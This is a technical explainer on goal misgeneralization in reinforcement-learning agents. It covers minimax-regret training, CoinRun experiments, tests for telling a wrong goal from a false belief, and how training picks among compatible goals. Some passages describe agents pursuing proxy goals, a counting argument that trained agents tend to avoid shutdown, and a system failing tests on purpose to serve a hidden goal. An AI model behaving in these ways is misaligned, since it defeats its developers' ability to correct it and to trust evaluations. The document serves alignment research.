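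- *Robust prioritized level replay*, which keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It samples new levels, estimates the agent's regret on them, keeps those with the highest estimates and trains only on levels from the store.
- *ACCEL*, which does the same but also adds edited copies of stored levels. In the main experiments, the edits could move a maze wall or the mouse's starting position but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

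The replay and editing methods approximate minimax regret, while domain randomization approximately maximizes expected utility.

Agents trained with domain randomization misgeneralized in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests until distinguishing levels made up around 10% of training. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization. Agents that did badly on the distinguishing levels still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy, so they had kept their skills.

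The regret-based methods mostly needed fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them generalized correctly at a 1% share of such levels, and some did so at lower shares. They succeeded because they found the rare levels on which the agent did badly and trained on them far more often than random sampling would have. With exact regret values, ACCEL was the most robust method and generalized correctly in all three games at every positive share tested.

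Regret-based runs took roughly twice as long as the others, about 80 minutes instead of 40 in the cheese games, because estimating regret required sampling extra levels. But the extra computing time does not seem to explain their advantage. In Cheese on a Dish, the experimenters extended domain randomization from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. At a share of 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing, as expected if longer training reduces ε. At lower shares, they still did worse than most of the regret-based agents had after 200 million steps.

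### Where regret-based training still fails

Theorem 2 assumes an adversary that can find the worst levels, but the methods in the experiments had to find them by sampling. Each method's agents therefore misgeneralized when the share of distinguishing levels fell below some threshold. With no distinguishing levels in training, the replay method had none to find, and ACCEL's restricted edits couldn't create any. When edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even without distinguishing levels in the original distribution.

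An agent can also generalize correctly to some levels and not others. In Cheese in the Corner, the experimenters took one trained agent for each method and share and moved the cheese around a fixed maze. They found "blind spots", cheese positions where an agent performed worse even though it could find the cheese elsewhere.

A more serious problem is that regret depends on the best achievable return, which developers usually don't know. In these small mazes, the experimenters could compute it exactly by searching for the best route. They also tested estimating regret as the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level minus its recent average, which could be computed in other tasks too.

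In the coin game, this estimate can be too low. Suppose the wall-following agent has never reached the coin in a level where the coin is away from the wall. The highest utility it has achieved there and its recent average are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0. Its true regret is 1, but the adversary has no incentive to choose the level.

In the coin game, a little random exploration would correct the estimate, but in Keys and Chests an agent is unlikely to do well by chance in a level with only three chests. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse in Keys and Chests than domain randomization, apparently because copying and editing levels amplified the effect of its biased estimates.

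Better regret estimates would therefore help. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) notes that computing regret is intractable for many complex tasks. It proposes an approximation that consistently improved performance with all the regret-based methods it considers.

### Two per cent in CoinRun

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, α was above 0. They describe goal generalization as "greatly improved" at that share, and more randomization improved it further. At their default of 100,000 training levels, 2% would be about 2,000 levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes the 2% as preventing goal misgeneralization, which is a stronger claim than the original.

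Some of those 2,000 levels would not have distinguished the goals, because their randomly placed coins lie on the route to the end, so α was probably below 0.02. If training stopped within 0.02 of the optimum, on a scale from 0 to 1, Theorem 1 permits an agent that always runs to the end, but the trained agents mostly didn't behave that way.

This does not contradict the theorem, which, like Friedl and colleagues' lemma, shows only what training may produce. Every level with a misplaced coin provides some training signal for going to the coin. A training algorithm that keeps receiving this signal may produce a coin-following policy, even though it could have stopped at a worse one.

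Domain randomization still produced misgeneralizing agents in Cheese in the Corner at several times the 2% share, so the CoinRun result doesn't make 2% safe in general. The value of α alone doesn't determine the outcome, even within a single game.

Cheese on a Dish provides direct evidence of this. In the main experiments, the agent's input encoded the position of the cheese once and that of the dish six times, which gave the network a slight bias towards using the dish. When the input encoded the dish only once, all the methods, including domain randomization, were somewhat robust even with few distinguishing levels. The change did not alter U or the mazes, but it affected which goal the agents learned. Theorem 1 leaves out this kind of inductive bias by design. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that the goals agents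 pursue in new mazes depend on their whole training history.

### What the guarantee assumes

Developers who use minimax training need to be able to train on distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, but they don't need to know the proxy goal or recognize such levels in advance. The paper argues that training on these levels is often realistic, because simulators and learned world models can generate a very wide range of situations.

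If the developers of the coin game could build only levels with the coin next to the wall, the adversary would have only those three levels to choose from. The wall-following agent would have a worst-case regret of 0 and would satisfy the minimax objective perfectly. Theorem 2 would still cover any mixture of those three levels, but not deployment, where the coin can be away from the wall. The paper suggests that this case may need other approaches, such as training agents to recognize unfamiliar situations and ask an expert for help.

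The reward also has to be correct in the rare levels. Suppose it comes from a sensor next to the wall, where the coin is expected to be. In levels where the coin is elsewhere, the sensor rewards agents that go to the wall and not those that go to the coin. A coin-following agent would then have high regret in these levels, so the adversary would concentrate training on them and the agent would learn to go to the wall. Under ordinary training, the faulty sensor would affect only 2% of levels, but minimax training amplifies the signal from rare levels even when it is wrong. The paper acknowledges that rewards may be misspecified in such cases and leaves solutions to future work.

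The assumption that the agent can see the level also matters. Suppose we add levels to the coin game in which the lights are off and the agent sees neither object. The adversary can put the coin anywhere, so no policy can have a worst-case regret below 2/3, which the agent gets by picking a position at random. In the lit levels, an agent could then follow the wall two-thirds of the time and the coin otherwise without raising its worst-case regret. It would satisfy the minimax objective while pursuing the wrong object most of the time.

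The paper's extension of Theorem 2 to partly observed levels allows for this by adding a term to the bound, which in this example is 2/3. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes the corresponding problem during training. Once the agent has reached the best possible bound on all levels, the adversary samples only levels where regret can't fall further. That paper proposes a refined objective, and the goal misgeneralization paper suggests that a similar refinement could restore the incentive to improve on other levels.

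Even when all the assumptions hold, low regret is not the same as safety. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that an agent can fall short of the optimum and still be beneficial, so regret can't show whether the agent does harm. The paper proposes comparing the agent with the *baseline value*, the value attained if nobody deploys an agent.

If nobody collects the coin in the agent's absence, the baseline in the coin game is 0. The wall-following agent earns 1/3 in deployment, so deploying it is better than doing nothing, despite its regret of 2/3. In another task, the best policy might earn 1 and doing nothing 0.99. An agent that earned 0.98 would have a regret of only 0.02, which Theorem 2 allows when ε is 0.02, but the developers would have done better not to deploy it.

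## How can a wrong goal be told from incompetence or a false belief?

If any utility can serve as the learned goal Ũ, almost every failure counts as the pursuit of some goal. A useful definition therefore needs a test of whether an agent pursues a particular Ũ. This distinction matters because developers can correct a false belief by giving the agent better information, but an agent with the wrong goal would use that information to pursue that goal more effectively.

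### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of predicting what a system will do. One treats the system as a *device*, which reacts to each input according to a table. The other treats it as an *agent*, which has a goal and mostly picks the best action for it. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A Go-playing network is easier to predict as an agent. Its weights are a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but a goal of winning predicts its moves well, even if the network only reacts to the board and never searches ahead.

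To make the comparison exact, let τ be an observed trajectory, meaning a record of what the system saw and did. The *agent mixture* and the *device mixture* are

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η_agt(R) · p(τ | R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d η_dev(d) · p(τ | d).

The first sum runs over candidate goals R and the second over candidate devices d. Each weight η is a prior, meaning how plausible a candidate is before anyone watches the system. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev), by Bayes' rule.

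Orseau and colleagues tested whether an agent or a device better explained the path of a triangle on a grid with four coloured balloons. An agent's goal could be to reach any one of the balloons, while a device could react only to its last move and the cell in front of it. A triangle that ran in circles was classified as a device. Another took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, but was still classified as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions. A third headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It was classified as an agent only when the prior allowed agents to change goals along the way; otherwise, the device mixture explained its path better.

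Langosco and colleagues use this test in their formal definition of goal misgeneralization. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its test trajectories. Bayes' rule also gives the posterior probability that the agent has goal R, which is proportional to p(τ | R) · η_agt(R).

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20 × 20 grid with four kinds of scripted trajectory. The possible goals were every accessible square, plus the intended goal, which could move between trajectories. Trajectories that went to the goal's old location after it had moved had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, as did trajectories that went to the correct location. For a policy that had memorized one path and moved at random elsewhere, the probability was about 0.07. The test therefore separates a wrong goal from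 incompetence in clear cases, though the experimenters wrote each policy to be a clear case rather than training it. They acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

### Which prior excludes the third position?

The coin game is small enough that we can do the calculation by hand. Suppose we watch an agent in deployment once in each of the nine arrangements of the coin and the wall. We consider two possible goals, reaching the coin (U) and reaching the wall (Ũ), with a prior of 1/2 each.

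Following Orseau and colleagues, we assume that an agent takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the other two positions at random. We don't know ε, so we average over all values from 0 to 1. If the agent takes the best action for a goal in k of T levels, the probability of its behaviour given that goal is

(1/2)^(T−k) / [(T + 1) · C(T, k)],

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k levels out of T.

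An agent that follows the wall reaches it in all nine levels, so its behaviour has probability 1/10 under Ũ. It reaches the coin in only three, so its behaviour has probability 1/53,760 under U. The agent mixture averages the two, giving about 0.05. A device has a separate reaction to each arrangement, and with a uniform prior over its reactions, each observed choice has probability 1/3. The nine choices together therefore have probability (1/3)^9, or 1/19,683, under the device mixture. The posterior probability that the wall-follower is an agent rather than a device is 0.999, and the posterior odds of Ũ over U are 5,376 to 1.

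The policy that goes to the third position when the coin and the wall differ reaches each object in only three levels. Its behaviour has a probability of 1/53,760 under either goal, which is lower than its probability under the device mixture, so it is probably a device. Both policies earn 1/3 under U, but under the definition the wall-following policy is a case of goal misgeneralization and the other is a different kind of failure.

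Watching each arrangement twice sharpens the contrast, but allowing more goals removes it. The last two rows of this table cover 19,683 equally weighted goals, one for each deterministic policy. Each goal rewards doing exactly what its policy does.

| Times each arrangement is seen | Goals allowed | Probability that "follow the wall" is an agent | Probability that "third position" is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
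| Once | Coin, wall | 0.999 | 0.27 |
| Twice | Coin, wall | Over 0.9999 | 0.007 |
| Once | One per policy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Twice | One per policy | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The result therefore depends mainly on the prior over goals and much less on the prior split between agents and devices. If the prior probability that the system was an agent had been only 1 in 10, the wall-following policy would still have come out at 0.99 after one look at each arrangement.

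To keep calling the third-position policy incompetent, we also need a prior that rules out the policy's own goal almost completely. Suppose we allow the coin, the wall and the policy's own goal, and give the last a weight of only one in 100,000. After two observations of each arrangement, the probability that the policy is an agent is already 0.84. More observations would raise it further, because the policy's own goal predicts everything it does.

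### Moving right or moving to the wall

Langosco and colleagues compared two candidate goals in CoinRun by experiment instead of computing the mixtures. They had trained the agent with an *actor-critic* method, in which one part of the network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates future reward. The actor learns to choose actions that lead to high estimates from the critic.

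They first looked at the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic appeared to assign high value to being next to the end wall.

They then made the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, even though the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned something like "move right", while the critic had learned something like "be at the wall".

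This is good evidence about which of the two goals fits the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't rule out an agent that wants the coin and expects to find it as far right as possible. Langosco and colleagues introduce the problem with an agent that "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere". That sounds more like a mistake about where the coin is than a different goal.

### A score without a prior

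*Measuring Goal-Directedness* asks how well a utility predicts an agent's decisions, compared with guessing at random. Its measure is called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It can be computed as follows for a single decision and a given utility:

1. Build a family of model policies, in which the probability of decision d is proportional to exp(β · E[U | d, s]), where s is what the agent observes. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it approaches the best decision. Each model policy is as random as possible for the expected utility it achieves, so it assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does.
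2. Choose the β that best predicts the agent's decisions.
3. Take the average log probability that this model policy gives to the agent's decisions, and subtract the average for random guessing.

For example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model policy also does so 80% of the time, and the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so does one that always avoids it, because β may be negative.

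With three options, the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10. In the coin game's deployment, the wall-following policy scores 1.10 for Ũ and 0 for U, because it gets the coin no more often than a random policy. The third-position policy scores 0 for both. But in training, all these policies score 1.10 for both utilities, so the measure detects the wrong goal only after the coin has moved.

If the utility is unknown, the analyst picks a class of utilities and takes the policy's highest score across that class. The analyst then needs no prior over goals but must choose which variables the utility may depend on, and the score depends on that choice much as it would on a prior. For example, the third-position policy scores 0 for every utility that depends only on the agent's position and one object, but 1.10 if the utility may depend on the agent's position and both objects.

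The experiments used CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid where the agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. When the experimenters made a policy more random, its score fell towards 0, both for the true reward and for the best utility a neural network could find. They then enlarged the goal region from one square to as many as four and scored the optimal policies. Scores for the true reward fell, because doing well on an easier task is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing the goal. Scores for the best utility the network could find stayed high, because the policies headed for the nearest goal squares, which made those squares look like the whole goal.

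These policies were optimal for the true reward, yet a narrower goal predicted their behaviour better. So a higher score for some Ũ than for U doesn't show that an agent has stopped pursuing U.

### The same behaviour from a false belief

Both methods take the environment as given and look for a goal that explains what the agent does in it. But an agent acts on its beliefs about the environment, and those beliefs may be false.

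Suppose the coin is hidden, and the agent sees the wall and a cue, such as a glow at one of the three positions. In training, the cue marks the coin's position 60% of the time, and the wall marks it 90% of the time. Given the coin's position, the two are independent, and when either is wrong, it is equally likely to mark each of the other two positions. In deployment, the cue works as before, but the wall is in a random position.

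Consider an agent that wants the coin and still believes the training figures. If the cue and the wall are in different places, it weighs the three positions like this:

- The cue's position has weight 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03.
- The wall's position has weight 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.
- The third position has weight 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01.

The weights add up to 0.22, so the agent assigns a probability of 0.18 / 0.22, or about 82%, to the wall's position and goes there. If the cue and the wall agree, it goes to their shared position. It therefore follows the wall in every level, as an agent that wants the wall would. Both agents get the coin a third of the time in deployment, although following the cue would get it 60% of the time.

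There are many combinations in between. Suppose an agent values the coin at 1 and being at the wall at some extra amount v. The less it trusts the wall as a sign of the coin, the more it must like the wall for its own sake in order to follow it:

| Believed reliability of the wall | Agent follows the wall if v is above |
|---|---|
| 1/3 (no information) | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.17 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 90% | −0.68 |

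In the last row, the agent would go to the wall even if being there meant losing half a coin. We can infer from wall-following only that the agent's belief and its liking for the wall are together strong enough to produce it.

The agent mixture would give the wrong answer in this case if the analyst gave it the true deployment model. An agent that knew the wall was random and wanted the coin would follow the cue, so the mixture would assign wall-following to the goal Ũ. If the analyst used the training model instead, the two goals would explain the behaviour equally well. The definition by Friedl and colleagues also cannot distinguish the two agents when applied only to their policies, because those policies are the same.

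### Why simplicity does not choose between them

Armstrong and Mindermann argue against assuming that the simpler explanation is usually right. They use the setting introduced earlier, where a planner turns a reward function into a policy. A false belief about the wall is part of the planner.

An explanation of a policy pairs a planner with a reward function, and its complexity can be measured by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so describing the pair takes at least about as much information as describing the policy. But a short program can turn the policy into an uninformative explanation, such as "the agent wants to do whatever it does", so such explanations are close to the simplest possible.

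A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour must contain more information than the empty explanation, including how strong each of the person's biases is in different situations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that much of this information can't be inferred from the policy. Choosing the simplest explanation would therefore mean choosing the empty one. Simplicity also can't be used to distinguish a goal from its opposite, since reversing both the planner and the reward takes very little extra code. These results assume a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short.

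In the hidden-coin game, the explanation that the agent goes to the wall because it wants the wall is the shorter one, because it doesn't have to specify how reliable the cue and the wall are. Someone who prefers simpler explanations would therefore choose the wrong-goal explanation even if the agent had wanted the coin all along.

Watching the agent in more environments doesn't remove this kind of ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy, so more observation would add nothing. They conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and where others go wrong.

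### How much behaviour still predicts

Developers may care more about what an agent will do next than about why it acts as it does. Bellot and colleagues work out how far an agent's future actions can be predicted from its past behaviour.

They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility in its own causal model of the world. The agent is *grounded* in training if this model gives the right probabilities for the effects of each decision there. Observers can see those effects but not the model, and several models may fit the same data.

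In the main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In training, 40% of patients had a certain blood pressure. Treatment 1 worked for all of them, and treatment 0 worked for half. The AI will now treat patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at that value. Which treatment will it prefer?

The 40% contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the advantage of treatment 1. For the other 60%, the data don't show how either treatment would work at the new blood pressure, so their contribution in the AI's model may be anywhere between −0.6 and 0.6. The overall advantage of treatment 1 in that model is therefore between −0.4 and 0.8, and observers can't rule out either choice. If more than two-thirds of the training patients had had that blood pressure, with the same success rates, observers could predict that the AI would choose treatment 1.

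Bellot and colleagues then relax the assumptions. In *approximate grounding*, the AI's beliefs may be slightly wrong even about training. In *approximate inner alignment*, the AI has internalized its own measure of health, which is correlated with the one its developers specified. The table shows how each change affects the range.

| What observers assume | Advantage of treatment 1, as the AI sees it |
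|---|---|
| Correct beliefs about training, specified goal | −0.40 to 0.80 |
| Beliefs off by up to 0.1, specified goal | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| Correct beliefs about training, goal agrees in at least 90% of healthy cases | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| Correct beliefs about training, nothing known about the goal | −1 to 1 |

Here, a slightly wrong belief and a slightly wrong goal each widen the range of what the AI might prefer. The two ranges overlap so much that a surprising choice would rarely show whether the belief or the goal caused it.

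The 90% figure is an assumption about training. Observers don't have to know how the AI's goal relates to the specified one after the shift, because the bounds allow for every possibility. This makes the bounds cautious, and in the coin game they become empty. The wall-following agent's goal agrees with U in every training level, which is as high a correlation as one could ask for. But the lower bound in the third row has the form

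0.9 × (probability in training of the new situation together with success) − 1.

Training never puts the coin on the left and the wall on the right, so the probability is 0 and the bound is −1, even if we replace 0.9 with 1.

### Interventions that separate belief from goal

Economists who study choices also have to separate goals from beliefs, and they usually do it by assuming they know one of the two. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study that inferred what professional tennis players believed about their serves by reasonably assuming that they want to win. Conversely, if agents' beliefs match the true probabilities, an observer can infer their rewards up to a constant by watching them in two environments that work differently enough.

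*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) offers a similar response to Armstrong and Mindermann. It proposes gathering examples of behaviour on tasks where the reward is known, and learning from them how behaviour relates to reward. With a trained network, however, the developers know only the reward they specified, and they are trying to find out whether the network adopted it.

The hidden-coin game suggests some more direct tests. Each tries to change what an agent believes about the coin while leaving its goal alone.

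One test is to make the coin visible. An agent whose goal is the coin should then go to it, whereas one whose goal is the wall should still go to the wall. If the agent goes to the coin, it probably followed the wall earlier because of a false belief. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because an agent trained only with hidden coins may not recognize one.

One test is to offer the agent the coin's true position in exchange for part of a coin. An agent whose goal is the coin estimates that it has an 82% chance of finding it when the cue and the wall differ, so it should give up as much as 0.18 of a coin for this information. An agent whose goal is only the wall should give up nothing, because it can already see the wall.

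Giving the agent evidence can distinguish a false belief from a wrong goal, but only if the test is long enough. If the agent learns after each level where the coin was, it can update its estimate of how often the coin is at the wall. If that estimate comes from ten earlier levels, in nine of which the coin was at the wall, then six misses in a row lower it to 9/16, or 56%. This is below the cue's 60% reliability, so the agent switches to the cue. An agent whose goal is to reach the wall never switches. But if the estimate of 90% comes from 100,000 training levels and the agent gives them all equal weight, it takes more than 50,000 misses to make it switch, so a short test can't distinguish its false belief from a wrong goal.

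*Math for AI safety* lists masked observations among the interventions for studying an agent's model of the world. Masking the wall does not help here. An agent that wants the coin will follow the cue when it can't see the wall. An agent that wants the wall and believes the training figures will also follow the cue, because the wall is at the cue's position 56% of the time.

These tests suit agents that can learn or take in information after training. The CoinRun agents were feedforward networks without memory, so their actions depended only on the current screen. They couldn't have learned from a missed coin without further training, which would have changed the agent under test. For such a network, "it wants to go right" and "it thinks the coin is on the right" may be two descriptions of the same fixed reactions, neither more accurate than the other.

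### Evidence from inside the network

Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns what one can infer from a policy, so evidence about how a network computes its policy could in principle reveal more. Researchers often look for such evidence with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict some quantity from a network's internal activity.

Suppose a probe shows that an agent in the hidden-coin game represents the coin as probably being next to the wall. This doesn't show that the agent wants the coin, since an agent that wants the wall may have the same belief and not care where the coin is. To find out, the experimenter would have to change the representation. If she makes the network represent the coin as being on the left and the agent goes left, the belief guides its actions, as one would expect if it wants the coin. If the agent still goes to the wall, the belief probably doesn't affect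 where it goes.

The second step matters because, in CoinRun, anyone who took the critic's estimates as the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes because repeated failure may come from a lack of ability rather than a lack of the goal, and because a system with a wrong goal may behave well, or fail a test on purpose, when this serves that goal.

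Probes need labelled examples, which are hard to get for beliefs and goals. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trains a model to infer the desires, beliefs and goals of simulated agents. The experimenters can check these inferences because the simulator supplies the true answers. They also assume that the agents take nearly the shortest path to their goals, and the model can't learn goals outside a fixed set. Nobody has comparable labels for a network that acquired its goals in training.

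*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that no behavioural or mechanistic method can measure goal-directedness objectively. The coin game supports part of this claim, since whether the third-position policy counted as an agent or a device depended on which goals we allowed. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence when they call their probability subjective. But observers with different priors can still agree on much of what a policy will do. Anyone who gives the wall more than a tiny prior weight as a goal will conclude after a few levels that the wall-following policy will probably go to the wall in the next one, whether the wall is its goal or it only expects to find a coin there.

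## What decides which of several training-compatible goals is learned?

Watching an agent helps us predict its behavior only after it has been trained. To predict beforehand that an agent will follow walls, developers need to know how training selects among policies that earn the same utility.

### From a set of policies to a distribution

In the original coin game, "choose the policy that maximizes U" leaves 729 policies tied, and a rule that breaks the tie has to take in how training works. Let T stand for the whole training process: the training levels and their order, the reward, the network's architecture, the learning algorithm, and the procedure that sets the network's starting weights. What we need is a map

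T ↦ P_T(π),

where P_T(π) is the probability that the process T produces the policy π.

The output is a distribution because training is partly random. A number called the random seed typically determines the starting weights and the training levels, so two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce different policies. Mechanised causal graphs can list the policies that an agent might choose after training in a given environment. P_T also gives the probability of each policy.

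Suppose nine in ten training runs produce an agent that follows the wall and the rest produce one that follows the coin. The average U in deployment is then 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4, although each agent's expected utility is either 1/3 or 1. A different architecture could reverse these odds without any change to U or the training levels.

For a real network, researchers have to estimate P_T by training many agents or make an assumption about it.

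### Drawing a goal at random

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, take the second approach. They assume that the agent learns a goal in training, which they represent as a reward function that assigns a reward to each state. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions are optimal in all the states it visited in training. In CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the learned goal is drawn uniformly at random from this set.

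They use the assumption to study an agent that can choose to shut down in a new situation. Suppose the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step and could instead go to a room and stay there forever. Staying is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 times the room's reward, but the agent collects the reward for shutting down only once.

Staying in the room earns ten times its reward, so if a goal assigns 12 to shutdown and 1 to the room, shutting down is better, by 12 to 10. If we swap the two rewards, staying is better, by 120 to 1. The agent visited neither state in training, so the swapped goal is also training-compatible. With n such rooms, every goal that favours shutdown has n different counterparts that favour avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is three-quarters if there are three rooms. The counting argument comes from *Parametrically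 Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which applies it to many kinds of decision-making, including some far from optimal.

The result also requires that rewards are never negative, that the agent gives enough weight to later rewards, and that it can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

### A uniform draw in the coin game

The coin game has 27 possible outcomes, one for each combination of the positions of the coin, the wall and the agent. Only nine of them can occur in training. Suppose a goal assigns each outcome a reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In each of the three training contexts, a training-compatible goal must give the highest reward to the outcome where the agent is at the position shared by the coin and the wall. The rewards for the other 18 outcomes are unconstrained.

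In each of the six arrangements that separate the objects, the agent is therefore equally likely to prefer the coin's position, the wall's position or the third position. All 729 policies are equally likely, so the chance that an agent follows the same object in all six arrangements is 2/729, or about 0.3%. Its expected U in deployment is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9.

The CoinRun agents were too consistent to fit this prediction. This is probably because a uniform draw treats an agent's preferences in new levels as unrelated to its preferences in training levels, whereas a network uses the same weights in both.

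The prediction also depends on how we describe the goals. If the only candidates are "reach the coin" and "reach the wall", a uniform draw gives each a probability of 1/2, and the expected U in deployment rises to 2/3. So assuming a uniform draw doesn't by itself determine P_T.

The shutdown result can hold even if training makes some goals more likely than others. Suppose training makes each goal that favours shutdown at most k times as likely as any of its n counterparts. The odds that the agent avoids shutdown are then at least n to k. With 100 rooms and a tenfold bias towards shutdown, they are at least 10 to 1. In the coin game, swapping the rewards for the coin's and the wall's positions gives each coin-following goal only one wall-following counterpart. Since n is 1, even a small bias in training determines which goal is more likely.

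One could defend the uniform draw as an expression of ignorance about training. It would then describe what developers should expect when they know nothing about their network's biases, and they should abandon it as they learn more. Krakovna and Kramar present it as a simplification and say future work should relax it, along with the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all. *The Veto Variable* (2026) comments that their argument "moves the idealization from optimality to training-compatibility". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the related point that such theorems, when they rest on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals, give only limited support to the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals.

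### Colour, shape and luck

Experiments show that an agent can strongly favour one goal over others that are equally compatible with its training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. Colour and shape had both identified the goal perfectly in training, but the agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time. This figure comes from 102 trials and excludes those in which the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

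Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because the network is biased toward the features involved or because the proxy provides more frequent reward. Collecting keys, for instance, happens more often than opening chests. In their other maze environment, the agent kept using the corner as a proxy even when the cheese was only near it. Langosco and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the CoinRun agent's actor and critic to different inductive biases. The actor and critic also had different tasks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

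In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to find the source of the colour preference. They found that when the original game shrank its images for the agent, the lines vanished about half the time and the gems only about a fifth of the time. In a simpler maze they built without this flaw, the agents still mostly preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

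The explanation seems to lie in how the agent receives colour. It receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow shows up in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can find a yellow line using either. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds. When the researchers replaced the red line in the test with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the yellow gem, while others still preferred the gem. The agents that preferred the line had probably learned to look in the green grid, though an observer might conclude that they had learned to look for a shape.

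With plain black backgrounds, a new set of 100 agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one. This preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how much they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the choice of grid explains much, but not all, of the behaviour.

P_T can therefore be concentrated in one test and spread out in another. It can also include rare policies. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Developers who trained only five or ten agents would probably not see such a policy.

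### Goals from a training history

Brown and Young try to predict an agent's preferences from its training. They frame this as finding a map from a *training pipeline*, a sequence of training stages, to the agent's choices in new environments.

Their agents navigated 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of each agent further, each copy on one of eight objects, for a total of 108 agents. For the tests, they added a new colour and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran every agent 100 times on each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

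Training did not require the agents to behave consistently when they saw two objects. Even so, a single score per object for each agent predicted with 89.73% accuracy which object of an unseen pair the agent would choose more often. This is further evidence against the uniform draw, which would make preferences in new situations unrelated to one another.

The preferences followed several patterns:

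- Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.
- Preferences from the first stage persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds.
- If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and weakened learning about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

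Shape mattered more than colour here, while the agents in Langosco and colleagues' experiment followed colour. The two experiments used different networks and images, so neither result is a general rule about reinforcement learning.

### Simulating how preferences form

Brown and Young's prediction method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers that change during training. These numbers determine how much the agent values each feature, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on a goal raises its value towards a target and divides the increase among its features according to their salience.

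A simplified version reproduces the effects of shared features. Suppose all features are equally salient, their values start at 0, and training continues until the goal object has a value of 1.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the first stage gives red and diamond 0.5 each. The red cross therefore starts the second stage with a value of 0.5 and needs only 0.5 more, which red and cross share equally. Swapping the stages reverses the agent's preference between diamonds and crosses.

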